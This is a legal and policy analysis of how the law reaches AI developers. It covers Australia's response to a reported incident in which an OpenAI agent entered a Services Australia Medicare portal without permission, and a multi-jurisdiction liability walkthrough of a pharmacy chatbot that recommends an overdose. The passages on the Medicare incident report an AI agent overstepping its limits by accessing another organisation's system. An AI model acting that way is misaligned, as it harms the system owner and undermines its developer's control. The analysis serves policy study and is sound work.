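Australian law requires organisations to report some security incidents, but these duties fall mainly on the victims. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that suspects a serious leak of personal information it holds must assess it promptly and, if the suspicion is correct, notify the regulator and the people affected. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, a business that pays a ransom after an attack must report the payment within 72 hours (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*). Neither rule required OpenAI to report that its agent had entered someone else's system without taking personal information.

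That gap matters because a developer may know about such an incident before the victim does. Services Australia appears to have learned of this one only from OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks. It would not have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, so a reporting duty would also need to require developers to monitor their agents.

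OpenAI also holds most of the evidence. Services Australia's server records may show what the agent did on its systems, but OpenAI's records would show what instructions the agent had, which safeguards were missing and what staff knew. The computer offences cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, though prosecuting a foreign company for acts committed entirely overseas requires the Attorney-General's consent. Sparke Helmore warns that investigators would face jurisdictional problems and delays in collecting evidence. Australian police could ask the United States for help under the countries' mutual assistance treaty. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence, but a less cooperative developer might offer neither.

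### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI's disclosure. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had received OpenAI's email and was now helping to examine the government's response. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The report has since appeared on PM&C's website.

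PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for incidents like this one, where nobody seemed to intend harm. It supported keeping Australia's cooperative approach to cyber security, but giving it legal force through requirements to share information promptly and "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

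The third recommendation is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses. One option is to give developers that come forward protections similar to the existing limits on how the government shares information that companies give the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

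The eighth recommendation is for the Attorney-General's Department and other agencies to consider changing the criminal law. They could introduce criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, or a "failure to prevent" offence that applies when a model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions and would not have to prove intent.

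These recommendations may conflict. A developer that reports an incident quickly gives the authorities the best evidence that its precautions failed. If the new offence is broad and the protection for reports is narrow, lawyers may advise companies to say as little as possible. If the protection is too generous, a company could avoid prosecution by confessing. The government has not explained how it would balance the offence against the protection.

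The review also recommended encouraging AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. This is sensible in light of the Clearview case, but it would do little about a foreign laboratory that declined, whose agents could still reach Australian servers.

### From existing laws to a new regulator

The recommendations departed from the National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws and did not adopt the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that the government had proposed in 2024. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists reviews of how laws in areas such as copyright, health care and medical software apply to AI. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*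 still described established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

The main argument for that approach was that new rules should fill proven gaps. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had argued in 2025 that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, for harms that existing laws could not address even if amended. The Medicare incident is a good test of this view. Parliament could amend the computer offences and the reporting duties without mentioning AI, for example by requiring any company to report that its software had entered another organisation's system without permission. Duties to test models and let outsiders examine them are harder to write without mentioning AI, because they concern how developers work before anything goes wrong.

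On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and place legal duties on frontier developers, meaning companies that make the most advanced models. According to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the government would consider six duties:

- Maintain security controls during both development and deployment.
- Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
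- Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
- Allow independent evaluation of their models.
- Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
- Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not set out the penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also describes the duties as proposed. Legislation was already under discussion before November, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that new AI laws from 2027 might require companies to report breaches. The criminal proposals are less advanced than the regulatory ones, because the government has only accepted a recommendation to consider them.

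Albanese did not directly say whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. The notification duty would be the simplest to apply, since notification after 29 days is hard to call rapid. The duty to maintain security controls during development matters more, because it would cover unreleased models, which product liability law generally does not.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks the plan does not go far enough. He wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". His point about fines is persuasive for the largest developers, but with personal liability, prosecutors would again have the difficulty of proving what an individual knew, unless Parliament also made executives responsible for failing to take precautions.

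The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has a more practical objection. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where the government would find people capable of testing models and investigating incidents, and how it would judge their ability. The government intends the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, to assess models. The institute would need expertise comparable to the developers' to judge whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps.

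The proposed failure-to-prevent offence has a precedent in Australian law. Since September 2024 a company has been liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The AI proposal, by contrast, appears to make the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors might have to prove that the developer failed to take them, which would require its internal records.

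The proposed wording also refers to the company that developed the model, not the one running it. If an integrator's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the model's developer could be the defendant, even if the integrator had chosen the task and removed the safeguards. Which steps were reasonable would depend on how the developer had released the model, and Parliament would need to decide how long the developer of an open-weight model remained responsible after release.

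## One wrong answer from a pharmacy chatbot, tested under each law

Suppose a small firm builds a chatbot on a developer's general-purpose model through an API, and a pharmacy chain puts the chatbot on its website. A customer asks how much of a painkiller to take, and the chatbot recommends several times the safe dose. The customer follows the advice and suffers liver damage, with a loss of 200,000 in local currency. The firm can pay only 50,000. The firm's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability to the firm at one year's fees, which were 12,000. The pharmacy chain and the developer could each afford to pay the whole loss.

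Suppose also that the unaltered model gives the same wrong answer in tests, that the firm added no check on doses, and that the pharmacy never tested the chatbot. If the companies have to divide the loss, assume a judge would put half the responsibility on the firm and a quarter on each of the other two. No court is known to have decided a case like this, so several steps below are predictions.

### What the customer gains by suing the developer

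In most of these legal systems, a person with a single injury can collect the full amount from any company that is liable for it. This is joint and several liability. The companies then settle up among themselves, and the solvent ones cover for any that cannot pay. The result depends on which companies are liable:

- **All three:** The firm's share is 100,000, but it can pay only 50,000. If the others split the shortfall, the pharmacy and the developer pay 75,000 each.
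- **The firm and the pharmacy:** The firm pays 50,000 and the pharmacy 150,000. If the firm recovers 12,000 from the developer under their contract and passes it on, the pharmacy's cost falls to 138,000.
- **The firm and the developer:** The firm pays 50,000 and the developer 150,000.
- **The firm alone:** The customer gets 50,000, or 62,000 with the contract money, and bears the rest of the loss.

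If the pharmacy is liable, the customer gets the full 200,000 anyway, and the developer's liability mainly affects how much the pharmacy has to pay. If the pharmacy is not liable, the customer could lose up to 150,000 unless the law reaches the developer.

### What developers' contracts provide

The 12,000 cap does not bind the customer, who never agreed to it, and does not ordinarily bind the pharmacy, whose contract is with the firm. A pharmacy that has paid the customer can therefore ask the developer for a contribution of more than 12,000, if the developer was itself liable to the customer.

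A cap of this kind is standard. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability, including for negligence and strict product liability, to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement had a similar cap, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that the January 2026 version keeps the 12-month limit and that Google Cloud has a 12-month cap too.

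The firm might not recover even 12,000. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude indirect and consequential losses, and a developer could argue that compensation the firm paid to an injured stranger falls into that category. The firm would also have to show that the developer broke a promise, but Anthropic provides its service "as is", and OpenAI's 2025 agreement promised little more than that the service would match its documentation.

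The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's liability. The developers' indemnities mainly cover intellectual property claims, so they would not help the firm with an injury claim. Customers' indemnities are broader. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers had to cover claims related to their own applications, and ConductAtlas describes a similar obligation at Google Cloud. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their own or their users' inputs, and claims about uses that break Anthropic's rules. The pharmacy customer's question is an input, so Anthropic could try to rely on this clause, although the complaint is about the answer.

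None of these indemnities counts towards the cap. Under these terms, the firm could owe the developer 75,000, while the developer would owe the firm no more than 12,000. But the firm has only 50,000, and the pharmacy would be claiming that money too. An indemnity from a small integrator therefore protects a developer much less than its wording suggests.

Usage rules vary more. Google Cloud forbids customers from using its generative AI services for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban. A firm that built the chatbot on Google's model would probably have been in breach from launch. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are milder. They describe its services as not intended for diagnosis or treatment and make customers responsible for complying with healthcare law. Anthropic's commercial terms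 leave customers to decide whether a person should review the answers, and require them to warn users that factual statements may be false.

A developer's ban on medical use helps it against the firm that deployed the chatbot, but it is less useful against the injured customer because it shows that the developer foresaw the danger. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that medical use was unforeseeable, since it sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare.

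The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has proposed a model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, that would make indemnities protecting developers of the most powerful AI models unenforceable for claims under the bill.

### United States

The customer can sue all three companies. The negligence claim against the pharmacy is the most conventional, because the customer only has to persuade a jury that a careful pharmacy would have tested the chatbot or had a pharmacist check its advice.

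Strict liability against the firm depends on whether the chatbot is a product, which is uncertain because the complaint is about advice. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom guide, but suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be different. Under Judge Conway's approach in Garcia, the customer would complain about the missing dose check rather than the words on the screen, but the missing check is more the firm's mistake than the developer's.

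To win against the developer as a component maker, the customer would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective, since the developer gave this firm the same access as everyone else. The test in which the unaltered model gave the same wrong answer would help the customer. The developer would reply that all language models make occasional errors and that it had warned the firm about them. The outcome is uncertain. A negligence claim would also raise the question of whether the developer owed the customer a duty of care.

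How much each company pays depends on the state. In California, companies in a defective product's chain of distribution are jointly liable for the whole loss. The pharmacy may fall outside that chain because it used the chatbot to provide a service. In an ordinary California negligence claim, the companies are jointly liable for medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and distress.

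Florida has abolished joint and several liability for most such claims. If all three companies were at fault, the customer would collect 50,000 from each of the two solvent companies and lose the 50,000 that the firm could not pay. Defendants there can also ask the jury to assign part of the fault to a company that the customer did not sue, so the customer has good reason to include the developer from the start.

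Californian law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, and governed OpenAI's under the 2025 agreement. The state's courts can refuse to enforce "unconscionable" terms, but they usually uphold caps on liability for ordinary carelessness between businesses. The California Supreme Court held in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but that does not help the firm here. The firm has a better argument against the indemnity, because Californian courts do not usually read a general indemnity as covering the other side's active negligence or defective product. If the fault lay in the model, the developer might have to bear its share of the liability.

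### European Union

If the firm launches the chatbot on or after 9 December 2026, the firm counts as the manufacturer of a software product under the new rules. It could argue, like the newspaper in the horseradish case, that a wrong dose is only information, but that argument is probably weak.

The developer is probably liable as the maker of a component, since the firm plainly controlled the integration. The developer's main defence would be that the defect lay in the firm's decision to give dosing advice without a check. The test on the unaltered model weakens that defence, but the court would still have to decide how accurate the public may expect a general-purpose model to be about medicine. That question is the most uncertain step in the European claim.

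The chatbot might also count as a medical device. If the firm had failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement for such devices, the directive's presumption of defect could apply to the chatbot, but that would not prove that the model was defective.

The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer if it commissioned the chatbot or presented itself as the maker by putting its name on it. Many chains would do one or the other. Otherwise, the customer would have to bring any claim against the pharmacy under national contract or negligence law.

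Article 15 stops the companies from using their contracts against the customer. If all three are liable, the pharmacy and the developer end up paying 75,000 each. If the pharmacy is not liable, the developer pays 150,000.

Article 14 lets a company that has compensated the victim recover from the other liable companies under national law. Under Article 12, however, an integrator cannot recover from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the integrator had agreed by contract not to seek recovery. Leading AI developers are far too large to qualify for this exception.

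It is unclear whether this rule affects a large developer's cap. An integrator could argue that the exception for small companies would be pointless if large ones could avoid contributing by contract. The developer would answer that Article 14 leaves the matter to national law, which may allow such a cap, and this argument fits the text better. The dispute would matter more if the firm had more money. In this example it pays less than its fair share, so it has little to recover.

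The firm gets little help from rules on unfair terms. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive protects only consumers, and the Data Act's rules on unfair terms between businesses concern data. German courts review standard terms between businesses strictly, but Anthropic's terms choose Irish law for European customers, as did OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Irish law gives businesses more freedom to limit liability for services, so the cap would probably stand.

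### United Kingdom

The customer's best claim is against the pharmacy, for negligence. A pharmacy owes its customers a duty of care, and publishing untested dosing advice would be hard to defend. If the claim succeeds, the customer recovers the full 200,000.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not help the customer, because it may not cover software supplied online. The firm might owe the customer a duty of care because it built the chatbot for pharmacies and could foresee who would rely on it. The claim against the model's developer is much weaker, because neither the firm nor the pharmacy tested the chatbot properly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding view is that this makes a duty of care unlikely. The customer could reply that people obviously ask chatbots about medicines.

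The firm would therefore most likely pay 50,000 and the pharmacy 138,000 to 150,000, depending on the contract claim. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the pharmacy can ask a court for a "just and equitable" contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. To recover from the developer, it would have to show that the developer owed the customer a duty, which is the same difficulty the customer would face.

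English law could favour the firm more than Irish law. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a cap in a company's standard terms must be reasonable, and a court considers the company's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In the 1996 case about faulty local tax software, the courts refused to enforce a supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. A leading AI developer's cap of 12,000 looks vulnerable too. But Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to British customers. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law if the company imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act, which would be hard to prove against a company that uses Irish law throughout Europe.

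The Act also bans terms that exclude liability for negligently caused personal injury. But in Thompson v T Lohan (1987), the Court of Appeal held that the ban did not stop two companies from agreeing which of them would pay the compensation for a worker's death, because his widow could still recover in full. The ban therefore protects an injured customer, but not a firm that has agreed to pay the compensation.

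### Australia

The customer can sue the pharmacy in negligence, and perhaps for breach of the guarantee that services come with due care and skill. The guarantee is less certain to apply if the chatbot was free and the customer bought nothing. Section 137C of the Competition and Consumer Act prevents people from recovering damages for personal injury under the broad ban on misleading conduct, even though that ban seems to fit a false dosing recommendation.

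The strict liability rules for unsafe goods probably do not help either, because both the firm and the developer seem to supply services. A negligence claim against the developer would again depend on whether it owed the customer a duty of care. The pharmacy would probably pay most of the loss, as in the UK. Australian law limits each defendant's liability for some financial losses to its share of the responsibility, but this does not apply to personal injury, so the customer would not lose the firm's share if the firm could not pay.

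Australia gives the firm the most protection against the developer's contract. Unfair terms in standard-form contracts are void if one party is a small business. Since November 2023, that has meant a business with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance, is not reasonably necessary to protect the legitimate interests of the party it favours, and would cause detriment. The developer would point out that its liability cap applies to both sides. The firm could reply that the indemnities are lopsided, because the developer covers only intellectual property claims.

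Choosing Californian law might not protect the developer. In Karpik v Carnival (2023), the High Court applied the Australian rules to a cruise passenger's contract made overseas on American terms, because the company carried on business in Australia. It held the contract's ban on class actions void. If a court also struck out the cap, the firm could claim more than 12,000, but only if the developer had broken a promise or been careless.

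### Laws that would not pay for the injury

Other laws could still apply to the developer without compensating the customer. In the United States, the FTC might act against the developer over its marketing or for continuing to supply the firm, but the customer would not normally receive money for the liver damage.

Data protection law would not help much either, because a bad answer is not in itself a data breach. The customer could argue that a dose calculated for them is inaccurate personal data, but the argument is novel and a court might well reject it.

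### If the developer ran the app itself

If the customer had asked the developer's own chatbot and won the case, the developer would have to pay the full 200,000. It could not blame the firm's design or claim that it knew nothing about the use.

The EU claim would be the simplest, because the developer would be the manufacturer of the whole product. An American customer would still have to show that the chatbot was a product with a defective design, or that the developer was negligent. The developer's terms of use might require the claim to go to private arbitration.

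A British customer would still rely mainly on negligence, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would prevent the developer from excluding liability for injury caused by its negligence. A paying subscriber might have a better claim because the Act requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, which includes safety, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as digital content or as a service. In Australia, a paying subscriber could rely directly on the consumer guarantees, which would apply to the developer whether the chatbot counted as goods or a service.

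### If the developer published the weights

If the firm had downloaded the model and run it itself, it would have paid the developer no fees and might have no contract beyond a licence. Open-source licences usually disclaim almost all liability, so the firm would not recover the 12,000 either.

If the developer had given away the model's weights, it could still be liable in the EU for the defective component unless the directive's open-source exemption applied. In the United States, the developer would argue that it had no dealings with the firm. An English court would probably see even less reason to impose a duty of care than if the firm had used the model through an API. In Australia, the developer could also argue that giving the weights away was not a supply.

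Publishing the weights makes one part of the customer's case easier, because an expert can run exactly the same version of the model years later, which may be impossible with an API. The firm's own fine-tuning and instructions would also have to survive for the test to be fair.

### If a public hospital ran the chatbot

Judicial review would not compensate the customer, who would need an ordinary claim to recover the 200,000.

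In England, the hospital would be liable in negligence much as the pharmacy would, and a government-run scheme would usually pay the damages. In Australia, the customer could sue in negligence, although state laws give public authorities some extra protection. The consumer guarantees might not apply because a public hospital may not be carrying on a business.

In the EU, the developer's liability would not change, but the hospital's might. In a French case about a heated mattress that burned a patient during surgery, the Court of Justice held in 2011 that a country may make public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment, as long as the patient and the hospital can still sue the manufacturer. The ruling concerned the old directive, and it is uncertain whether French courts would treat a chatbot as equipment.

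The change could be most serious in the United States, where governments have immunity from many claims. Texas allows some claims against public hospitals for injuries caused by the use of tangible property, but its Supreme Court held in 1994 that information in medical records is not tangible. A Texas hospital would probably argue that a chatbot's advice is not tangible either. If the hospital won, the customer could recover only the firm's 50,000 and whatever the developer had to pay.

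### The cases against the three questions

In all four legal systems, a developer's contract with an integrator does not reduce what the developer owes an injured stranger, and the developer is easiest to sue when it runs the app. The systems differ most over API access, which the EU probably treats as a product component, Australia probably treats as a service, and American and British courts have not yet classified. American states also differ over who bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay.

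The cases show a different pattern from the pharmacy example. Data protection law most clearly covers a developer's own conduct, but regulators have had trouble making their orders effective. Product liability lets courts award damages, but claimants must first prove what the model contributed.

| Case or law | Does the law cover the developer? | Can anyone trace the harm to it? | Can a court or regulator act against it? |
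|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (US) | Possibly, as a component maker, if the allegations against Google were true | Never tested, because the parties settled | Yes, but the settlement ended the case |
| Doe v. xAI and Stability AI (US) | Undecided | Alleged only; it is hard to identify the model behind an outside app | Yes for damages, but nobody can recall published weights |
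| Rytr (US) | Only in limited situations, such as when a supplier had reason to know of deception | The FTC identified no published fake review | Yes, but the FTC cancelled its own order |
| Product liability (EU and UK) | Probably in the EU; doubtful in the UK | The EU's disclosure rules and presumptions help claimants | Harder if the developer has no European presence |
| Australian Consumer Law | Yes for misleading conduct; doubtful for unsafe API access | The claimant must prove it without presumptions | Yes if it carries on business in Australia, as Valve did |
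| Italy's order against OpenAI | Yes, for its own training | Yes, because the alleged breaches were its own | A court annulled the order because Ireland had become responsible |
| Clearview AI (UK and Australia) | Yes, according to tribunals; a UK appeal is pending | Yes, because it collected the images | In principle, but neither country has enforced its order |
| Government decisions and Workday (UK, US and Australia) | Rarely; a US court let a claim proceed against Workday as an alleged agent | Often through the public body's or employer's records | Judicial review ordinarily binds only the public body |
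| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal (Australia) | Doubtful under existing law; the government has proposed new duties | Yes, because OpenAI admitted the access | No prosecution, and much of the evidence is overseas |

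## Courts or new statutes: the dispute over how to reach developers

In most countries, the pharmacy customer's claim against the developer depends on questions that no court has settled, such as whether API access is a product and whether a developer owes a duty of care to strangers. Some lawyers trust judges to answer these questions by extending negligence law. Others want legislatures to cover developers explicitly by statute. A third group thinks integrators and deployers should bear most of the responsibility, and fears that lawsuits against developers would delay useful products.

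### Extending negligence law case by case

The fullest argument for relying on judges comes from a Yale law professor, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, includes both negligence and product liability. He argues that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today, and that it suits them better than product liability because it does not depend on a sale. A developer can cause harm by running an unreleased model, letting thieves copy its weights or giving the weights away. It can be negligent in any of these cases, but product liability would often not cover them.

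He also thinks product liability focuses too much on customers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A similar problem could arise with image models, since a customer who wants few restrictions may be satisfied with a model that harms the people in its pictures. Negligence law instead considers everyone the developer could foreseeably injure.

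Ramakrishnan acknowledges gaps in current law and suggests two ways for judges to fill them. One concerns the duty of care. American negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and only rarely against purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a famous stock trader's trained parrot escapes and somebody loses money by following its tips, the trader owes them nothing. He argues that, under existing doctrine, a developer whose carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer would also owe nothing.

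He wants courts to require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty would be narrower than a general duty to avoid causing distress, which might let users sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to. His best precedent is Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud. He points out that a developer has an even closer connection to the wrongdoing because it made the agent.

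One of his examples resembles the Medicare incident. A model repeatedly enters a database and damages nothing, but the owner has to spend a lot investigating. American tort law offers the owner no remedy, so he suggests a duty based on the federal computer crime statute. A claimant would then have to prove carelessness rather than criminal intent, the requirement that makes Australia's computer offences so hard to use against OpenAI.

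Ramakrishnan's other proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. A claimant must normally show what the developer did carelessly, which takes internal records and expert witnesses. Under the proposal, a claimant could reach a jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, for example that it encouraged a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer carelessness but would not have to. Courts already allow a similar inference in negligence cases when the accident is a kind that ordinarily does not happen without carelessness. Ramakrishnan would count behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a serious wrong in a human or if it violated clear safety expectations. A chatbot that recommends several times the safe dose of a painkiller would probably meet the second test.

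The malfunction rule would help most against a developer that runs its own app. If an integrator has fine-tuned the model and written its instructions, a malfunction suggests that someone was careless but does not show who. The claimant would still need to test the original model against the modified one, as Hacker and Holweg propose for the EU.

### Expertise, delay and the limits of lawsuits

A common objection is that judges do not understand AI well enough. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that courts and state attorneys general may lack the specialised knowledge to oversee complex systems, and that uneven enforcement could fall hardest on small companies. But judges and juries already decide cases about aircraft and drugs with the help of expert witnesses. Finding independent experts may be the harder problem. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading outside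 testers used to work at the large developers and depend on them for access to models. His malfunction rule would let some claimants do without expert evidence of carelessness.

Delay is a more serious weakness. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, acknowledge that a tort case can take years, that the great majority of viable claims settle, and that states may reach different results, as they did on gun makers' liability for mass shootings. They still argue that courts can judge a new technology on the facts of each case and are harder for an industry to influence than a single regulator. The Garcia settlement shows a drawback of relying on courts, because no appeals court reviewed the ruling on component makers.

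Ramakrishnan, who argued in a 2024 newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, now concludes that lawsuits are not enough. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for future claimants, so the fear of being sued can discourage it from looking. A developer that already expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce risks in advance, under independent supervision. He also suggests that legislatures could improve the incentives within tort law by increasing damages against developers that failed to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators.

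*Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) gives another reason for scepticism, arguing that liability after the event is unlikely to work well for models with so many uses because monitoring and enforcement are difficult. But it also rejects detailed rules that treat every use alike, so it offers little support for trying to solve the problem with one statute.

### Writing developers into the statute

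The case for legislation starts from the many defences developers can raise under current law. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a chapter on US law in a Cambridge handbook, identifies several. Many statutes and torts require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, and evidence is hard to get. The First Amendment may protect a model's output, or the model itself. Companies can also challenge a regulator's authority over AI. The chapter finds a possible way around each obstacle but predicts "protracted battles" in every case.

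An older article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes three defences a developer could combine if the terrorist group ISIS used its model, any one of which could defeat a victim's claim. The victim would struggle to prove that the developer knew about that particular use. The developer could also argue that ISIS broke the causal link by getting round the safeguards with elaborate prompts or fine-tuning. In some cases, the developer could also invoke Section 230.

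The Future of Life Institute's model bill would remove many of these arguments in any state that adopted it. It covers models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and that could cause death, serious injury or similarly severe harm if they ran without meaningful human control. The bill would treat such a model as a product, even if the developer supplied it as a service or through an API, and would treat the developer as its manufacturer. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

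The developer could escape liability only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt-writing would not count as substantial alterations, nor would any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". This last exclusion is especially hard on open-weight developers, who know that people retrain models to disable their safeguards. Hacker and Holweg's test would often put the liability on whoever removed the safeguards instead.

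Under the bill, the customer in the pharmacy example would no longer have to argue about whether the model is a product or a service, or about component makers. The integrator's failure to add a dose check would not count as altering the model. The customer would still have to prove that the model was defective, but the bill lists factors for deciding this, including the developer's testing before release and whether a person could have intervened in time. Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a judge could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. If the model was defective, all three companies could be jointly liable, to the extent that each had contributed to the harm.

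The bill also voids contract terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law for claims" under it. An integrator could cite that clause to challenge the 12,000 cap on the developer's liability, although the wording might cover only terms about where to sue and under which law.

Under the bill, victims would still have to find out which model an app used. Its definition would also cause disputes, because an image generator such as Stable Diffusion may not meet the requirement of working in two areas of human thought. If it does not, the bill would do little for the Tennessee teenagers. No state appears to have enacted the proposal.

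Legislatures have taken smaller steps. Ramakrishnan cites the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that would let people sue developers under product liability principles, and a California statute that already prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Australia is considering duties for frontier developers, while the EU has withdrawn its AI Liability Directive.

### Leaving most duties with integrators and deployers

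One argument for placing duties downstream is that integrators and deployers know best how people will use a product, as Reed and colleagues point out. The other is Ramakrishnan's case against stricter rules for developers, though he supports liability for careless ones. He argues that a model that helps biologists may benefit millions of people who never pay the developer, so a developer that had to pay for every misuse, however careful it had been, might withhold the capability. He also thinks that holding an open-weight developer liable after somebody else has removed its safeguards might make such releases too expensive.

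Some legislators have tried to limit this risk without removing developers' duties. AI Frontiers describes a California proposal, SB 813, that would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. The quality of such a shield would depend on the standards and who enforced them.

These are good arguments against strict liability for every misuse but weaker ones against a duty of reasonable care, which accounts for a model's usefulness and the cost of precautions. The argument from knowledge is also limited, because although the pharmacy chatbot's integrator knew more about patients, only the developer could correct the model that gave the wrong dose.

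### What happens when only the integrator must meet a standard

Rules that apply only to integrators could also change how much safety work the developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to study this effect.

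In the simplest model, safety is a single number. A developer and an integrator first agree how to share revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make its AI model, and the integrator can raise that level before selling the product. Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

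Suppose the companies split revenue equally, and every cost and revenue parameter equals one. If the developer contributes *d* and the integrator contributes *i*, final safety is *d* + *i*. The developer earns (*d* + *i*)/2 − *d*², and the integrator earns (*d* + *i*)/2 − *i*². The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Integrator's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
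|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.40; no rule for the developer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and the product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe, even though the companies would reach 0.50 without it. Because the integrator must bring the product up to 0.40 alone if necessary, and the developer knows this, the developer contributes nothing and earns slightly more. The integrator does more work for much less profit.

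Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect cannot occur if the rule's minimum is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it. They also simulated a more complicated market, where one developer and three integrators chose both safety and performance, and found that a rule for integrators alone reduced safety in two of the three products.

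Minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off, as the last row of the table shows. The companies could not reach that result through promises alone. Once the developer had contributed 0.50, the integrator could break its promise, add only 0.25 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The developer would expect this and contribute less from the start. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

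These results depend on simplifying assumptions. The companies' safety work is interchangeable in the model, so the integrator can always make up for a careless developer. In practice, an integrator with only API access may be unable to repair the AI model and might switch suppliers. The analysis also assumes that buyers pay more for safer products and that companies obey the rules, and it leaves out injured people and lawsuits. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the research does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

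The warning still applies to countries where injured people can sue the integrator and the deployer but probably not the developer, as seems likely in Britain. If courts expect little of integrators, developers may leave safety work to them. If courts expect more than the companies would have done voluntarily, the proof that safety declines no longer holds, though the integrator may still bear most of the cost.

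### Rules for companies that modify models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worry in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that rules for a model's original developer will fail if someone else can undo the safeguards. They focus on companies and individuals who modify a model, not businesses that use one unchanged, and mainly on the EU and the UK.

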